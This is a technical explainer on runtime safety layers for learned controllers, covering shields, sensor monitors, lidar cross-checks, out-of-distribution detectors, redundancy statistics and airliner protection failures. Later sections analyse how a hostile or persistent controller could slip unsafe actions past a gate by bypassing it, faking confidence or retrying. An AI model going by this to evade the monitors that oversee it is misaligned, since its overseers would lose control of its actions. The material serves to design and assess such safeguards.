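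The researchers measured these success rates against the repaired rules, which can be weaker than the originals but never stricter. In the mine, the repair put avoiding an explosion ahead of avoiding a flood. That was sensible, but people responsible for safety would want to make such decisions themselves. They could review the changes, which the system lists in readable form. The method also assumes that the agent can pause while the repair runs, which a mine pump may be able to do but an aircraft cannot. Georgescu and colleagues warn that repairs could become a computing bottleneck if the rules are long or need frequent changes.

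### How far the guarantee reaches

Like a safety filter, a shield enforces only the rule someone wrote. In Alshiekh and colleagues' version of Seaquest, the rule covered only when the submarine should and should not surface, so the shield would have let it steer into an enemy.

The guarantee also holds only while the environment behaves as the model allows. If the environment does something the abstraction rules out, Alshiekh and colleagues' game moves to a "paradise state", in which the player choosing actions has permanently won. This state is mathematically necessary because no shield can protect against every imaginable event. But from then on the shield allows every action, so it stops protecting the machine just when the model has proved wrong. A practical system should treat such an event as an alarm and hand control to a separate fallback.

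Part of the safety layer may also go unverified. In TempestPy, the user must write a function that converts the agent's observations into states of the model, except in the supplied grid worlds. If that function returns the wrong state, even a correct shield will look up the safe actions for the wrong state. People may find it hard to spot mistakes by inspecting the shield. Rieder, Pranger and colleagues (2025), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, observe that automatically computed shields are often about as difficult to interpret as the learned systems they guard.

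The main practical limit is the number of states, as it is for safe sets computed on a grid, and any history needed to check the rule multiplies that number further. One of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' grid worlds has 225 positions. When they added a rule requiring an agent that touches a bomb to reach a medic within ten steps and stay there for another, the model grew 22-fold, to 4,950 states. TempestPy stores every state individually, which Pranger and Könighofer say restricts it to small state spaces. Georgescu and colleagues use a limited form of temporal logic for which the computing time grows polynomially, whereas for the full language it grows doubly exponentially with the length of the rule.

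Designers keep models manageable by leaving out whatever has no effect on safety. In Pacman, the coins can be arranged in up to about 270 million ways for each position of the player and the ghost. The shield can ignore the coins because they don't affect whether the ghost catches the player. This works when a few quantities determine the danger, as in a board game or a tank. It is much less clear what to leave out for a car in traffic, let alone for a language-model agent on the open internet. For robots that move continuously, a barrier filter can replace the safety game. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026) use such a filter to make simulated robots complete timed tasks, such as recharging, throughout training.

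The safety guarantee holds only for the agent and the shield together. An agent trained behind a preemptive shield never tries the blocked actions, so it never learns that they are bad. An agent behind a post-posed shield may even have been rewarded for requesting them. Phan and colleagues trained some pendulum networks on the fallback's replacement commands, and these failed in much the same way without their safety layer. Anyone who removes a shield after training, perhaps because the agent now rarely triggers it, has to test the policy as though it had never had one.

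## What the monitor can and cannot observe

A monitor can apply a correct rule and still make the wrong decision, because it applies the rule to sensor readings, which can be wrong. For example, the car that can brake at 1 m/s² needs 6.125 metres to stop from 3.5 m/s. If a wall is 4 metres away but a faulty sensor reads 8, the monitor calculates *h* = 2 × 8 − 3.5² = 3.75 and leaves the learned controller in charge. The true value of *h* is −4.25, so no command can prevent the crash.

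Wrong data can also make the safety layer dangerous. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a failed inertial navigation system must not cause Auto GCAS to roll an aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. False readings have led to similar airliner accidents.

### From the sensor to the monitor

Safety layers therefore check data before using them. ASTM's runtime assurance standard assigns this check to a separate component called the input manager.

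Gautham et al. (2022), in *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection*, place monitors along the data path of an emergency braking system. A data monitor checks the sensor readings, a network monitor checks that they arrive intact, and a functional monitor checks that the controller's output fits its input. *Heterogeneous Runtime Verification of Safety Critical Cyber Physical Systems* (2020) describes a similar order for a simulated car with a camera and radar, where a second monitor checks the braking logic only after the data monitor confirms that the readings are within operating bounds. Hobbs and colleagues add checks for stale readings and for a missing heartbeat, the regular signal that shows a component is running.

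The monitor can detect sensor readings that are impossible, late or missing. But a reading of 8 metres when the wall is 4 metres away would pass these checks, and the monitor can detect that error only with a second source of information. If two sensors disagree, the monitor can detect that something is wrong but can't determine which sensor is correct, so critical systems often carry three.

The safety layer also needs a way to handle data that fail a check. Hobbs and colleagues describe a failure monitor that stops the safety layer from acting on such data. That is reasonable in an F-16, where a pilot is still flying. With a learned controller instead of a pilot, stopping the safety layer would remove all protection, so the machine needs a fallback that works without the failed sensor.

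Much of this no longer works when a learned perception system is the only source. Suppose a network turns camera images into a list of obstacles and sends it to both the learned controller and the monitor. If the network misses a lorry, both receive a report of an empty road. The report passes every range check, because empty roads are normal. This is a common-cause failure, and it resembles failures in real crashes. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reviewed four fatal crashes of partly or fully automated cars for which public investigation reports were available. In each one, the driving system had failed to detect an obstacle or had disregarded it.

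### When two situations look alike

Even working sensors may not settle the question. Suppose a camera shows a pale band across the road ahead. It could be the sky beneath a bridge, in which case the car can safely drive on, or the side of a white lorry, in which case it can't. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove a limit on how well any monitor can handle such a pair of situations. The limit involves three quantities:

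- Missed danger, *m*, is the probability that the monitor allows an unsafe action when the lorry is there.
- Needless refusal, *r*, is the probability that the monitor stops the car from driving on when the road is clear.
- Distinguishability, δ, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two situations give to any set of observations. It is 0 if they produce the same observations equally often and 1 if the observations always tell them apart.

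The theorem states that

*m* + *r* + δ ≥ 1.

When the lorry is there, the monitor lets the car drive on with probability at most *m*. The monitor decides from its observations, perhaps with some random choice, so a change of situation can alter the probability of any decision by at most δ. On the clear road, it therefore lets the car drive on with probability at most *m* + δ, and refuses with probability at least 1 − *m* − δ.

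If δ is 0.1 and the designer tolerates 1 per cent missed danger, the monitor must refuse the safe action at least 89 per cent of the time. With the same δ, if the designer accepts only 10 per cent needless refusals, the monitor may miss the danger 80 per cent of the time or more. Keeping both errors to 1 per cent requires a δ of at least 0.98. The proof covers every decision rule that uses the same observations, so a more sophisticated rule cannot avoid the limit.

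More readings help only if the sensor responds differently to the two situations. For a linear sensor with independent, normally distributed noise, Wan and colleagues show that the upper limit on δ grows with the square root of the number of readings. If that limit is 0.1 for one reading, the monitor needs at least 97 readings to raise it to 0.98, which takes nearly five seconds at 20 readings a second.

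Which error to favour depends on the consequences of each. Hobbs and colleagues note that false alarms are tolerable in a lift, since people can usually take the stairs, but the doors must not close on someone. One pilot said that a single unnecessary recovery by Auto GCAS would probably make pilots switch it off.

Wan and colleagues give three ways to stay safe without telling the situations apart:

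1. Designers can rule out the dangerous situation in advance, for example by keeping the vehicle on a road that lorries cannot cross.
2. The monitor can allow only actions that are safe in both situations, such as slowing down enough to stop before the pale band.
3. If no such action exists, the fallback controller can take over. Engineers must have verified that it is safe in both situations too.

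A designer who is willing to accept some risk has other options.

The same approach deals with ordinary measurement error. The monitor keeps a set of every state consistent with the readings and allows an action only if it is safe in all of them. If the wall could be anywhere from 7 to 9 metres away, the monitor treats it as 7 metres away. A better sensor shrinks the set, which reduces needless refusals. The guarantee fails if the true state lies outside the set, which can happen more often than designers expect. Wan and colleagues point out that if each of 13 quantities has its own 95 per cent interval and the errors are independent, all 13 intervals contain the true values only 51 per cent of the time.

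### Checking a network against a laser scanner

Another remedy is to give the monitor its own source of information. Bansal, Kim and colleagues observed that avoiding a collision takes much less information than driving. The safety layer only has to detect that an object is there and how close it is, not whether it is a van or a cow.

Their Perception Simplex gets this information from lidar, a scanner that measures how far laser beams travel before they hit something. On level ground, neighbouring beams in a vertical stack land along a flat line. The line turns upward at an obstacle, and a conventional program marks an obstacle wherever the angle changes by more than 10 degrees. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022), by the same group, uses this geometry to derive how tall an object must be before the program is guaranteed to detect it at a given distance. For the lidar on Waymo's cars,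 that height is under half a metre anywhere within its 75-metre range.

The safety layer compares these obstacles with the network's list. If an obstacle is missing from the list and the car could hit it before stopping, the safety layer brakes. The car must also drive slowly enough to stop within the distance *D* at which detection is certain, less a small margin. For speed *v*, delay *L* and braking rate *a*, this means

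*vL* + *v*²/(2*a*) ≤ *D*.

In the simulated car, which had a coarser lidar, *D* was about 21 metres for an object 75 cm tall. With braking at 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.01 seconds, the highest safe speed was 17.71 m/s, or 64 km/h. That delay looks optimistic, because the detector and the override together took up to 0.048 seconds in the timing tests. Using 0.048 seconds instead lowers the highest safe speed only slightly, to 17.4 m/s.

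Bansal and colleagues tested the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo's cars, which contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk. An automatic comparison confirmed that the detector had found 7,402 of them, and the researchers inspected the other 163 by hand. In 153 cases the label was larger than the object or out of place, and in 10 the detector had split a single vehicle into pieces. The researchers concluded that the detector had missed no obstacles. The labels represent fewer than 7,565 distinct obstacles, since the same vehicle can appear in many successive frames.

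A car approached a stationary vehicle in 2,400 simulations, some of which had the vehicle deleted from the network's list. Below 17.71 m/s, the car with the safety layer did as well as one that braked fully from the start. Above that speed, it had more collisions.

The guarantee covers only obstacles that are standing still or moving away. The proof covers the step that separates obstacles from the ground, but not the later steps that group points and remove noise. The guarantee also depends on the weather. By the researchers' rule of thumb, haze cuts the lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth. For the simulated car, haze would leave 10 metres of range and a safe speed of about 12 m/s. Dense fog would leave one metre. The program needs a ground point in front of the obstacle, but the lowest beam doesn't reach the ground until 3.9 metres away, so the guarantee would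 not hold at any speed in dense fog.

### Letting the safety layer use learned outputs

Perception Simplex brakes too often because its lidar program cannot determine which lane an obstacle is in. In *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), the safety layer gets lane positions from the learned system. The safety layer brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in the next lane, and ignores anything farther away.

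Safety standards normally forbid a safety layer from relying on unverified outputs. The paper allows the layer to use a learned function's unverified output if neither that function nor the obstacle detector feeds into the other. The layer may not use anything that feeds into the obstacle detector, because one fault could then corrupt both the detector and its check. Under this rule, the original guarantee still holds when only obstacle detection fails. If lane detection fails too, the new design can be riskier than Perception Simplex, though no riskier than the learned system alone.

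The rule leaves a gap because lane detection and obstacle detection can both depend on the same earlier image processing, even if neither feeds into the other. A fault in that processing could corrupt both the obstacle list and the lane positions the safety layer uses.

The researchers tested the design in CARLA, a driving simulator, with faults that made the learned system ignore a stationary obstacle. Each figure comes from ten runs.

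| System | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | 10 | 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 | 1 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 | 7 |

The car did not hit the obstacle in the next lane under any system. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the car stopped safely with either safety layer but never finished the route. In a second simulator, the safety layer sent the planner the missed obstacle's position, and the car completed 29 of 39 runs, usually by changing lanes early.

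The tests assumed working sensors and correct lane detection, so they show the benefit of using lane positions but not the harm wrong positions could cause. The learned system also used the lidar, so a lidar fault could make both layers fail.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

For tasks with no simple check like this, researchers build detectors that flag inputs unlike the training data, because they expect a network to be less reliable on such inputs.

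Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that most such detectors measure something other than whether an input is out of distribution. Some measure how uncertain the network is about its answer, and others measure how far its internal description of an input lies from those of the training examples. Training a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks doesn't require it to learn what separates dogs from cats. When such a network was shown dogs, a distance-based detector scored 0.537, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

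Detection performance also varies widely with the type of fault. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on nine faults in a simple lunar-landing game. With each detector set to catch 95 per cent of faulty steps, it measured the false-alarm rate, the share of normal steps that were also flagged. The best detector's rate was almost zero for added noise, 49 per cent for gradual drift and 85 per cent for delayed observations, though a time stamp would reveal most delays immediately.

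Alarms can also come too late. One detector separated gradual drift from normal flight better than the others. When it was set to stay silent on normal test data, it took an average of 326 steps to raise an alarm, with only 334 left in the run. *RAPT* (2026) reports a similar problem with humanoid robots. Several detectors separated normal from abnormal behaviour reasonably well overall, but lost sensitivity when the researchers limited false alarms to 0.5 per cent of episodes.

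*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) combined three monitors for a network that finds runways in images. One checked that the aircraft's position and angle were within the intended landing approach. Another looked for unusual brightness, colour or texture, and the third looked for unusual activity inside the network. By a strict standard, the network was wrong on 20.2 per cent of 2,212 test images. The monitors caught about half of these errors, but they also rejected correct results on 31.1 per cent of all images. Among the results they accepted, 17.7 per cent were still wrong, so the results they rejected were only slightly worse than average.

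On images that were badly out of focus or full of random noise, the monitor of image appearance caught every error, but only because it rejected every image. With the heaviest frosted-glass blur, it missed about 30 per cent of the errors and rejected correct results on 43 per cent of all images. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors still reject too many correct results for safety-critical use.

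Better scores would still be weaker evidence than the lidar bound, because a detector's error rate covers only the faults that its testers thought to include. The bound follows from geometry and covers every obstacle that meets its conditions, which engineers can list and check. Unfamiliarity also doesn't reliably indicate error, since networks get some unfamiliar inputs right and some familiar ones wrong. Detectors may be more useful for recognising when the conditions of a bound no longer hold. For example, Perception Simplex needs a way to recognise haze, because a car that misses it will drive faster than its lidar can support.

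## How much safety an independent layer adds

A lidar scanner is a useful check on a camera network because the two should rarely miss the same obstacle. If each missed one obstacle in 1,000 and their misses were statistically independent, both would miss only one in a million. Three such layers would all miss only one in a billion. Nobody can demonstrate a rate that low by testing the whole system, but if the layers were independent, engineers would only have to test each one a few thousand times.

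Multiplying the layers' failure probabilities is valid only if the layers fail independently, meaning that the failure of one doesn't change the probability that another fails.

### Why separately written programs fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, considered all the programs that programmers might write to the same specification. For each input *x*, let θ(*x*) be the proportion of those programs that fail on *x*. Later authors call θ(*x*) the difficulty of *x*. The average of θ(*x*) over the inputs that occur in use is *p*, the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on a randomly chosen input.

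Now choose two programs separately. On input *x*, both fail with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging this over the inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = *p*² + Var(θ).

The variance, Var(θ), measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. Programs chosen this way fail independently only if the variance is zero, which means all inputs are equally difficult.

Suppose that 99 per cent of inputs never cause a failure, and that each program fails with probability 0.1 on each of the others. Then *p* is 0.01 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. Both programs fail with probability 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times the one in a million that multiplying *p* by itself gives. The second program reduces failures by a factor of ten instead of 1,000, because the first program fails only on difficult inputs, and the second has a one in ten chance of failing on those too.

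A low failure rate does not make failures independent. If every input had a 0.001 probability of making a program fail, *p* would be the same as before, but both programs would fail together on only one input in a million.

Eckhardt and Lee also calculated the effect on majority voting among several programs. They assumed that a typical program fails on two inputs in 10,000, and that a few inputs are much more difficult than the rest. Under those assumptions, the system needed 17 programs to get below one failure in a billion, whereas five would have been enough if failures were independent. Adding programs can also make a wrong result more likely. If 60 per cent of programs fail on an input, a vote among three is wrong 65 per cent of the time, and larger votes are wrong more often.

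The formula gives an average over all possible pairs of programs. A particular pair might share no failures, but the engineer who commissions them cannot know this beforehand.

A learned controller and its safety layer are not two attempts at the same program, so each has its own difficulty function. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the formula for this case, which Littlewood and Miller had derived earlier:

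P(both fail) = *p*_A × *p*_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if the two layers tend to fail on the same inputs. It is negative if each tends to work well on inputs where the other often fails, and the two then fail together less often than the product of their overall failure rates. This is the mathematical case for building the layers on different principles. A camera network may misread an oddly painted lorry that lidar detects normally, but fog affects both. Engineers can rarely calculate the covariance, because they would need to know how often each layer fails on every kind of input.

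### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program to the same specification without discussing it with each other. Each program had to decide from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. It produced 241 true-or-false values for each input, and any wrong value counted as a failure.

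Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23, including those six, were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the inputs.

Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 expected if the failures had been independent, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The excess was about 100 standard deviations, far too large to be chance. Eight programs failed at once on two of the inputs.

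Students who had never met made the same mistakes. For example, a program can tell whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them, which must be 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot one of these cases. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the same result in exact arithmetic but not when the computer rounds its numbers. About half of the faults involved at least two programs. Even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

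The result angered supporters of N-version programming, the technique of running several versions of a program together. Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), who had helped invent the technique, and three former students argued that Knight and Leveson had tested casual classroom work. They objected that 200 acceptance tests were too few and that a six-page specification left little room for diversity. They also cited a UCLA experiment that had found very few identical faults among six programs.

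Knight and Leveson answered their critics in 1990 in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their programs had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The students had done their own testing before the 200 tests, which were only an entry requirement. Knight and Leveson had kept the specification short to leave out design details that would have made the programs more alike. They mainly argued that counting identical faults does not test independence, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They also cited a NASA study, which one of the critics had worked on, that had likewise rejected independence for 20 programs developed by a method close to UCLA's.

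The reply is convincing on independence, since the critics had published no statistical test of it. The objection about size is stronger, because the programs were small and written by students, and Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one application they had tested. But Eckhardt and Lee's formula predicts dependence wherever some inputs are harder than others, so independence would have been more surprising.

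Redundancy still helps when failures are dependent. In Knight and Leveson's data, a single program failed on an average of 0.07 per cent of inputs, and three programs voting together failed on 0.004 per cent. Voting therefore cut the failure rate by a factor of about 17. If the programs had failed independently, it would have cut the rate by a factor of more than 600.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. Two or more programs failed on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of this gain came from outvoting a single program that had caused more than half of all the failures.

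### One simple core instead of several equal versions

Several versions also cost more than one. Sha's 2001 paper on the Simplex architecture took this into account with a small model, which Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides about the paper, lays out. It starts from three assumptions: complexity breeds bugs, the last bugs are harder to remove than the first, and every budget is limited. One formula that fits them is

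*R* = e^(−*kCt*/*E*).

*R* is the probability that a program runs for time *t* without failing. *C* is the program's logical complexity, meaning how much work it takes to verify. *E* is the effort spent on the program, and *k* is a constant.

If a team splits its budget equally among three versions of a program, each version's reliability falls from *R* to *R*³ because it receives a third of the effort. Suppose one program built with the whole budget would be 90 per cent reliable. Each of the three versions would then be only 73 per cent reliable, and a majority vote among them would be 82 per cent reliable, still less than the single program, even if their failures were independent.

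Foo's conclusion that the single program is nearly always better is too strong. By the formula, if failures are independent, voting is more reliable once the single program's reliability passes about 96 per cent. When the single program is 99 per cent reliable, for example, the three versions together reach 99.7 per cent. Safety-critical software should be well above the 96 per cent threshold, so the argument against equal versions in such software depends on shared failures. If the single program is 99.9 per cent reliable, each of the three versions fails 0.3 per cent of the time, and voting loses its advantage if about a third of those failures are common to all three.

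Reducing complexity helps at any level of reliability. Suppose a team could spend its whole budget on a single program that is 90 per cent reliable. If it instead spends half on a core that is one-tenth as complex, the core is 98 per cent reliable. The complex program, built with the other half, is only 81 per cent reliable, but in a Simplex architecture its failures reduce only performance as long as the core works. The safety of the system therefore rises from 90 to at least 98 per cent on the same budget.

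The core can be this simple because it meets only the critical requirement. *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of lecture slides based on Sha's own, gives the example of power steering. A driver must be able to steer when the power fails, even if steering is harder, so the car keeps a mechanical link between the steering wheel and the tyres.

The percentages only illustrate the argument. Many other formulas fit the same three assumptions, and an engineer would need failure data to choose between them. The model also doesn't establish whether a simple enough core exists, which depends on the machine and is harder to answer for an aircraft than for a steering column.

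### A layer that may be perfect

If a layer is simple enough, assessors can also argue that it has no design faults at all, rather than estimate how often it will fail. Littlewood and Rushby developed this idea from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code, and its designers had to show that it would fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and so much simpler that engineers might plausibly claim it has no design faults.

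Littlewood and Rushby call such a system possibly perfect. Perfect means that no design fault will ever make it fail in a critical way, however long it operates. Nobody can be certain of this, so an assessor estimates *p*_B, the probability that the simple system is imperfect. Let *p*_A be the probability that the complex system fails on a given demand. The argument then takes four steps:

1. Both systems can fail together only if the complex one fails and the simple one is imperfect.
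2. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect simple system fails every time the complex one does.
3. Perfection belongs to the whole design and does not vary from one demand to the next. If *p*_A is known, learning that the simple system is imperfect therefore gives no information about whether the complex one will fail on this demand.
4. The probability that both fail is therefore at most *p*_A × *p*_B.

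An assessor can therefore multiply the two probabilities without assuming that the failures are independent. A difficult demand can make both systems fail, but the second step allows for that by giving an imperfect system no credit.

If *p*_A is one in 1,000 and *p*_B is one in 100, the bound is one in 100,000. This figure is an average over two possibilities. There is a 99 per cent chance that the simple system never fails through a design fault, and a 1 per cent chance that it is imperfect and the reactor is no better protected than with the complex system alone.

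The two systems may also share a sensor or a misunderstanding of the requirements. Littlewood and Rushby set aside a probability *C* for such common-cause failures and assume that they always defeat both systems. The bound becomes

*C* + (1 − *C*) × *p*_A × *p*_B.

With *C* at one in 100,000, the total is about two in 100,000. Improving the systems further hardly helps. If *p*_A and *p*_B both fall to one in 10,000, their product falls to one in 100 million, but the total stays just above one in 100,000. British nuclear guidance recommends claiming a probability no lower than one in 100,000 for common-cause faults. An engineer who wants to claim a lower figure needs stronger evidence about what the layers share.

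Assessors do not know *p*_A and *p*_B exactly, and their beliefs about the two may be linked. An assessor who sees the complex system fail in testing may wonder whether the designers understood the requirements, and so lose confidence in the simple system too. Littlewood and Povyakalo's rule for handling this, which Littlewood and Rushby quote, is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95 per cent sure that *p*_A is below one in 10,000, and 90 per cent sure that *p*_B is, can be at least 85 per cent sure that the two systems fail together less than once in 100 million demands.

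Littlewood and Rushby extend the bound to a monitor that watches a system in continuous use and raises an alarm when the system breaks a safety rule. In runtime assurance, the fallback controller must then take over, so the claim of perfection has to cover the monitor, the switch and the fallback together. The bound is useful only if all three are simple enough to support that claim. Detectors of unfamiliar inputs are known to miss some errors, so a safety layer that depends on one has a *p*_B of 1, and the bound shows no benefit from adding it. Such a layer may still prevent many accidents, but an engineer again needs the covariance to calculate how many.

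Even a perfect monitor can only check the rule it was given. How well that rule matches the real danger can vary with conditions, so Littlewood and Rushby treat the match as a matter of reliability rather than perfection. False alarms need a separate claim, because a monitor can cause them while the main system is working properly. If a false alarm would be dangerous, Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the monitor may need a probability of imperfection as low as one in a million for that kind of error.

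### A guarantee that holds for any controller

Littlewood and Rushby's bound depends on *p*_A, which measures how often the complex system fails. If that system is a trained network, engineers would have to estimate *p*_A again after each retraining. Wan and colleagues prove a bound that does not contain *p*_A, and they call this result a separation theorem.

Their safety layer is a gate that works out a set of allowed actions from its own observations before each decision. The set excludes unsafe actions, meaning those that could break the safety rule or leave the fallback unable to recover. If the controller proposes an action outside the set, the fallback takes over.

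The theorem states that, for any single decision, the highest probability of any controller getting an unsafe action carried out equals the probability that the allowed set contains one. This is because the worst possible controller will pick an unsafe action whenever the set contains one, and no controller can get one through otherwise. A check that is right about most actions is therefore not enough, since every action it allows has to be safe.

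The probability of breaking the safety rule during a run is at most the sum of the gate's error probabilities at each step, plus η, the remaining risk that the design-time safety argument is wrong. That argument has to cover the fallback. The bound stays the same if engineers replace the controller during the run, even with one that has access to the machine's true state and is optimized to cause an accident. A poor controller triggers the fallback more often, which reduces performance.

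If the allowed set is wrong once in a million decisions and the machine makes ten decisions a second, the bound grows to 3.6 per cent after an hour. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend confining all the statistical uncertainty to the estimate of the machine's state. Suppose there is a 99.99 per cent probability that the gate's set of possible states contains the true one throughout the run, and a fixed calculation picks out the actions that are safe in all of those states. The calculation adds no chance of error, so the bound is 0.01 per cent plus η, however many decisions the machine makes.

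The estimate also has to be valid for every controller, so engineers cannot calibrate it only on recordings of one controller. Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron's drone filter ended up with too small a safety margin because its estimate was calibrated that way.

The theorem requires that nothing bypass the gate, so the controller must have no other way to operate the machine's motors or valves. The Therac-25 lacked this protection. A bypass can also be indirect. Wan and colleagues give the example of a gate that skips its check whenever the controller reports high confidence, which a hostile controller would always do. The controller may safely suggest actions to the gate, provided that its suggestions can only remove actions from the certified set.

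This guarantee does not depend on the controller, and it does not assume that the controller's failures are statistically independent of the gate's. Wan and colleagues allow for a controller that proposes a dangerous action exactly when the gate is wrong.

In return, Wan and colleagues' bound does not improve when the controller is good. This would amount to setting *p*_A to 1 in Littlewood and Rushby's formula, which would raise the bound in the earlier example from one in 100,000 to one in 100, before accounting for common causes. Littlewood and Rushby's product is more useful for a stable controller with a well-measured failure rate. Wan and colleagues' bound suits a controller that changes often or might learn to exploit the gate, but it requires a much better gate.

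### What happens when the controller tries again

Many gates judge each proposal separately, for example by using a trained network to score it. Suppose such a gate wrongly passes 5 per cent of unsafe proposals. That rate applies to a controller that makes one proposal and accepts the gate's decision, but modern planners often try again after a rejection, or generate many candidates and use one that passes.

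The table shows the probability that the gate passes at least one proposal when every proposal is unsafe. That probability depends on how the gate's errors on different proposals are related.

| Proposals | Gate passes all or none | Independent errors | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 5% | 40% | 50% |
| 20 | 5% | 64% | 100% |
| 50 | 5% | 92% | 100% |

The figures for independent errors come from 1 − 0.95^*k*, where *k* is the number of proposals. In the worst case, the gate's errors never overlap, so each new proposal adds another 5 percentage points until the total reaches 100 per cent. Although independence between layers is welcome, retrying is more dangerous when a single gate's errors are independent of each other, because each attempt is another chance to get through. Even a controller that isn't hostile can get an unsafe proposal through if it keeps trying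 different ones.

An engineer can limit the number of attempts and tighten the gate to match. If the controller may make 50 proposals and the total risk must stay at 5 per cent, the gate may pass no more than 0.1 per cent of unsafe proposals. This works however the errors are related, but it doesn't help if the number of attempts is unlimited. If the gate instead certifies the whole set of allowed actions in advance, further attempts cannot add an unsafe action to that set. Shields and barrier filters already work this way when their models are correct and the machine's exact state is known.

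The theorem covers only one gate. If a machine has separate gates for different outputs, such as steering and braking, engineers would have to work out the risks again, because the information each gate needs can depend on which outputs the other gates allow.

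## Aviation accidents in which protective automation took part

A safety layer that can move the controls can cause an accident by acting when it should not or by blocking a necessary command. The calculations for independent layers deal mostly with a different problem, dangers that the layer misses. Airliners provide the best record of accidents caused by the layer itself, because they have carried protective automation for decades and official investigators publish detailed reports. None of the aircraft described here had a learned controller; the automation overruled human pilots.

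Several of the cases involve the angle of attack, the angle at which the oncoming air meets the wing. A larger angle gives more lift up to a limit, beyond which the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. Small vanes on the outside of the aircraft measure this angle. Envelope protection is software that keeps an aircraft within limits such as a maximum angle of attack, whatever the pilot commands.

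### False readings that the computers accepted

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when its nose suddenly dropped without a command from the captain. *In-flight upset* (Australian Transport Safety Bureau, 2011) traced the drop to the flight control computers, which were responding to a stall that did not exist.

Two protective functions acted together. One prevented stalls and could move the elevators (the tail surfaces that tilt the nose up or down) by about 4 degrees in those conditions. The other countered the nose's tendency to rise at high speed and could add 6 degrees.

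The computers received angle-of-attack readings from three units. For most measurements they used the middle of three values, so that one bad value could do no harm. They treated the angle of attack differently because vanes 2 and 3 were close together on the right side of the aircraft. If the aircraft slipped sideways, both could be wrong in the same way and outvote a correct reading from vane 1. The computers therefore used the average of readings 1 and 2, with these safeguards:

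1. They compared all three readings 25 times a second.
2. If reading 1 or 2 strayed too far from the middle value, they kept using the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
3. If a reading stayed wrong for more than one second, they rejected its unit for the rest of the flight.
4. Otherwise, after the 1.2 seconds, they took the next average of readings 1 and 2 without checking it.

On this flight, unit 1 began sending brief false values, or spikes, probably by attaching the label of one measurement to the value of another. One spike started the 1.2-second wait, and another happened to coincide with its end. The true angle was 2.3 degrees and the spike was 50.6, so the computers used an average of about 26 degrees and commanded the full 10 degrees of elevator.

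The false values had begun two minutes before the drop. The nose went down to 8.4 degrees below the horizon. The captain pulled back on his sidestick at once, but it had no effect for about two seconds. The aircraft lost 690 feet, and almost everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were hurt, 12 of them seriously. A smaller drop followed less than three minutes later.

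The crew had little chance of preventing either drop. They received stall and overspeed warnings and many fault messages, but no indication that the flight controls were at risk. The only remedy was to switch off the air data from unit 1, and they received no message to do so. Eight days later Airbus issued a procedure for this fault. When it recurred on another Qantas A330 that December, the crew switched off the air data after 28 seconds, and the aircraft did not pitch down.

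Each flight control computer also had two channels that checked each other, with software written by different teams. Both teams had worked from the same specification, so both channels accepted the spike. Knight and Leveson's experiment would lead one to expect this weakness, though here the shared error was in the specification, not the programming. Airbus had introduced the error while correcting a problem found in flight tests. The redesigned software has no 1.2-second wait, and it rejects a unit whose readings keep jumping.

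In the Qantas case, only one of the three units was wrong. On 5 November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack vanes on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 with 109 people on board froze as it climbed away from Bilbao. From then on they gave a reading of about 4.5 degrees, according to the interim report by Germany's accident investigation bureau, BFU (2015).

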